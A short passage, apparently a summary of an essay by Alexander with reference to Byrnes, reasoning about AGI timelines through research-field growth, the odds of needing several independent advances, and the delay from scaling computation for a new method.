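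Today may also not be a random moment. To the objection that the easiest ideas are found first, Alexander replies that fields usually attract more researchers as they mature, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI now has far more researchers than it had in 2017, and AI systems do a growing share of the work, so the rule seems to slightly overestimate the wait for a single advance. But AGI may need more than one, in which case the rule is too optimistic. If two independent advances each have a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance that both arrive by then is only about 6%.

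A new method may also take time to work well after it is discovered. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander attributes most of that delay to building up computing power that companies now have. A new method could therefore reach full scale quickly, and Byrnes expects this to happen abruptly. But the first version might use computation inefficiently, as his critics predict, and then the delay from the first formula would be added to the wait for the discovery. If the method arrived in three years but needed 1,000 times more computation than was available, growth of 10.7-fold a year would take another 2.9 years to supply it, and AGI would be about six years away.
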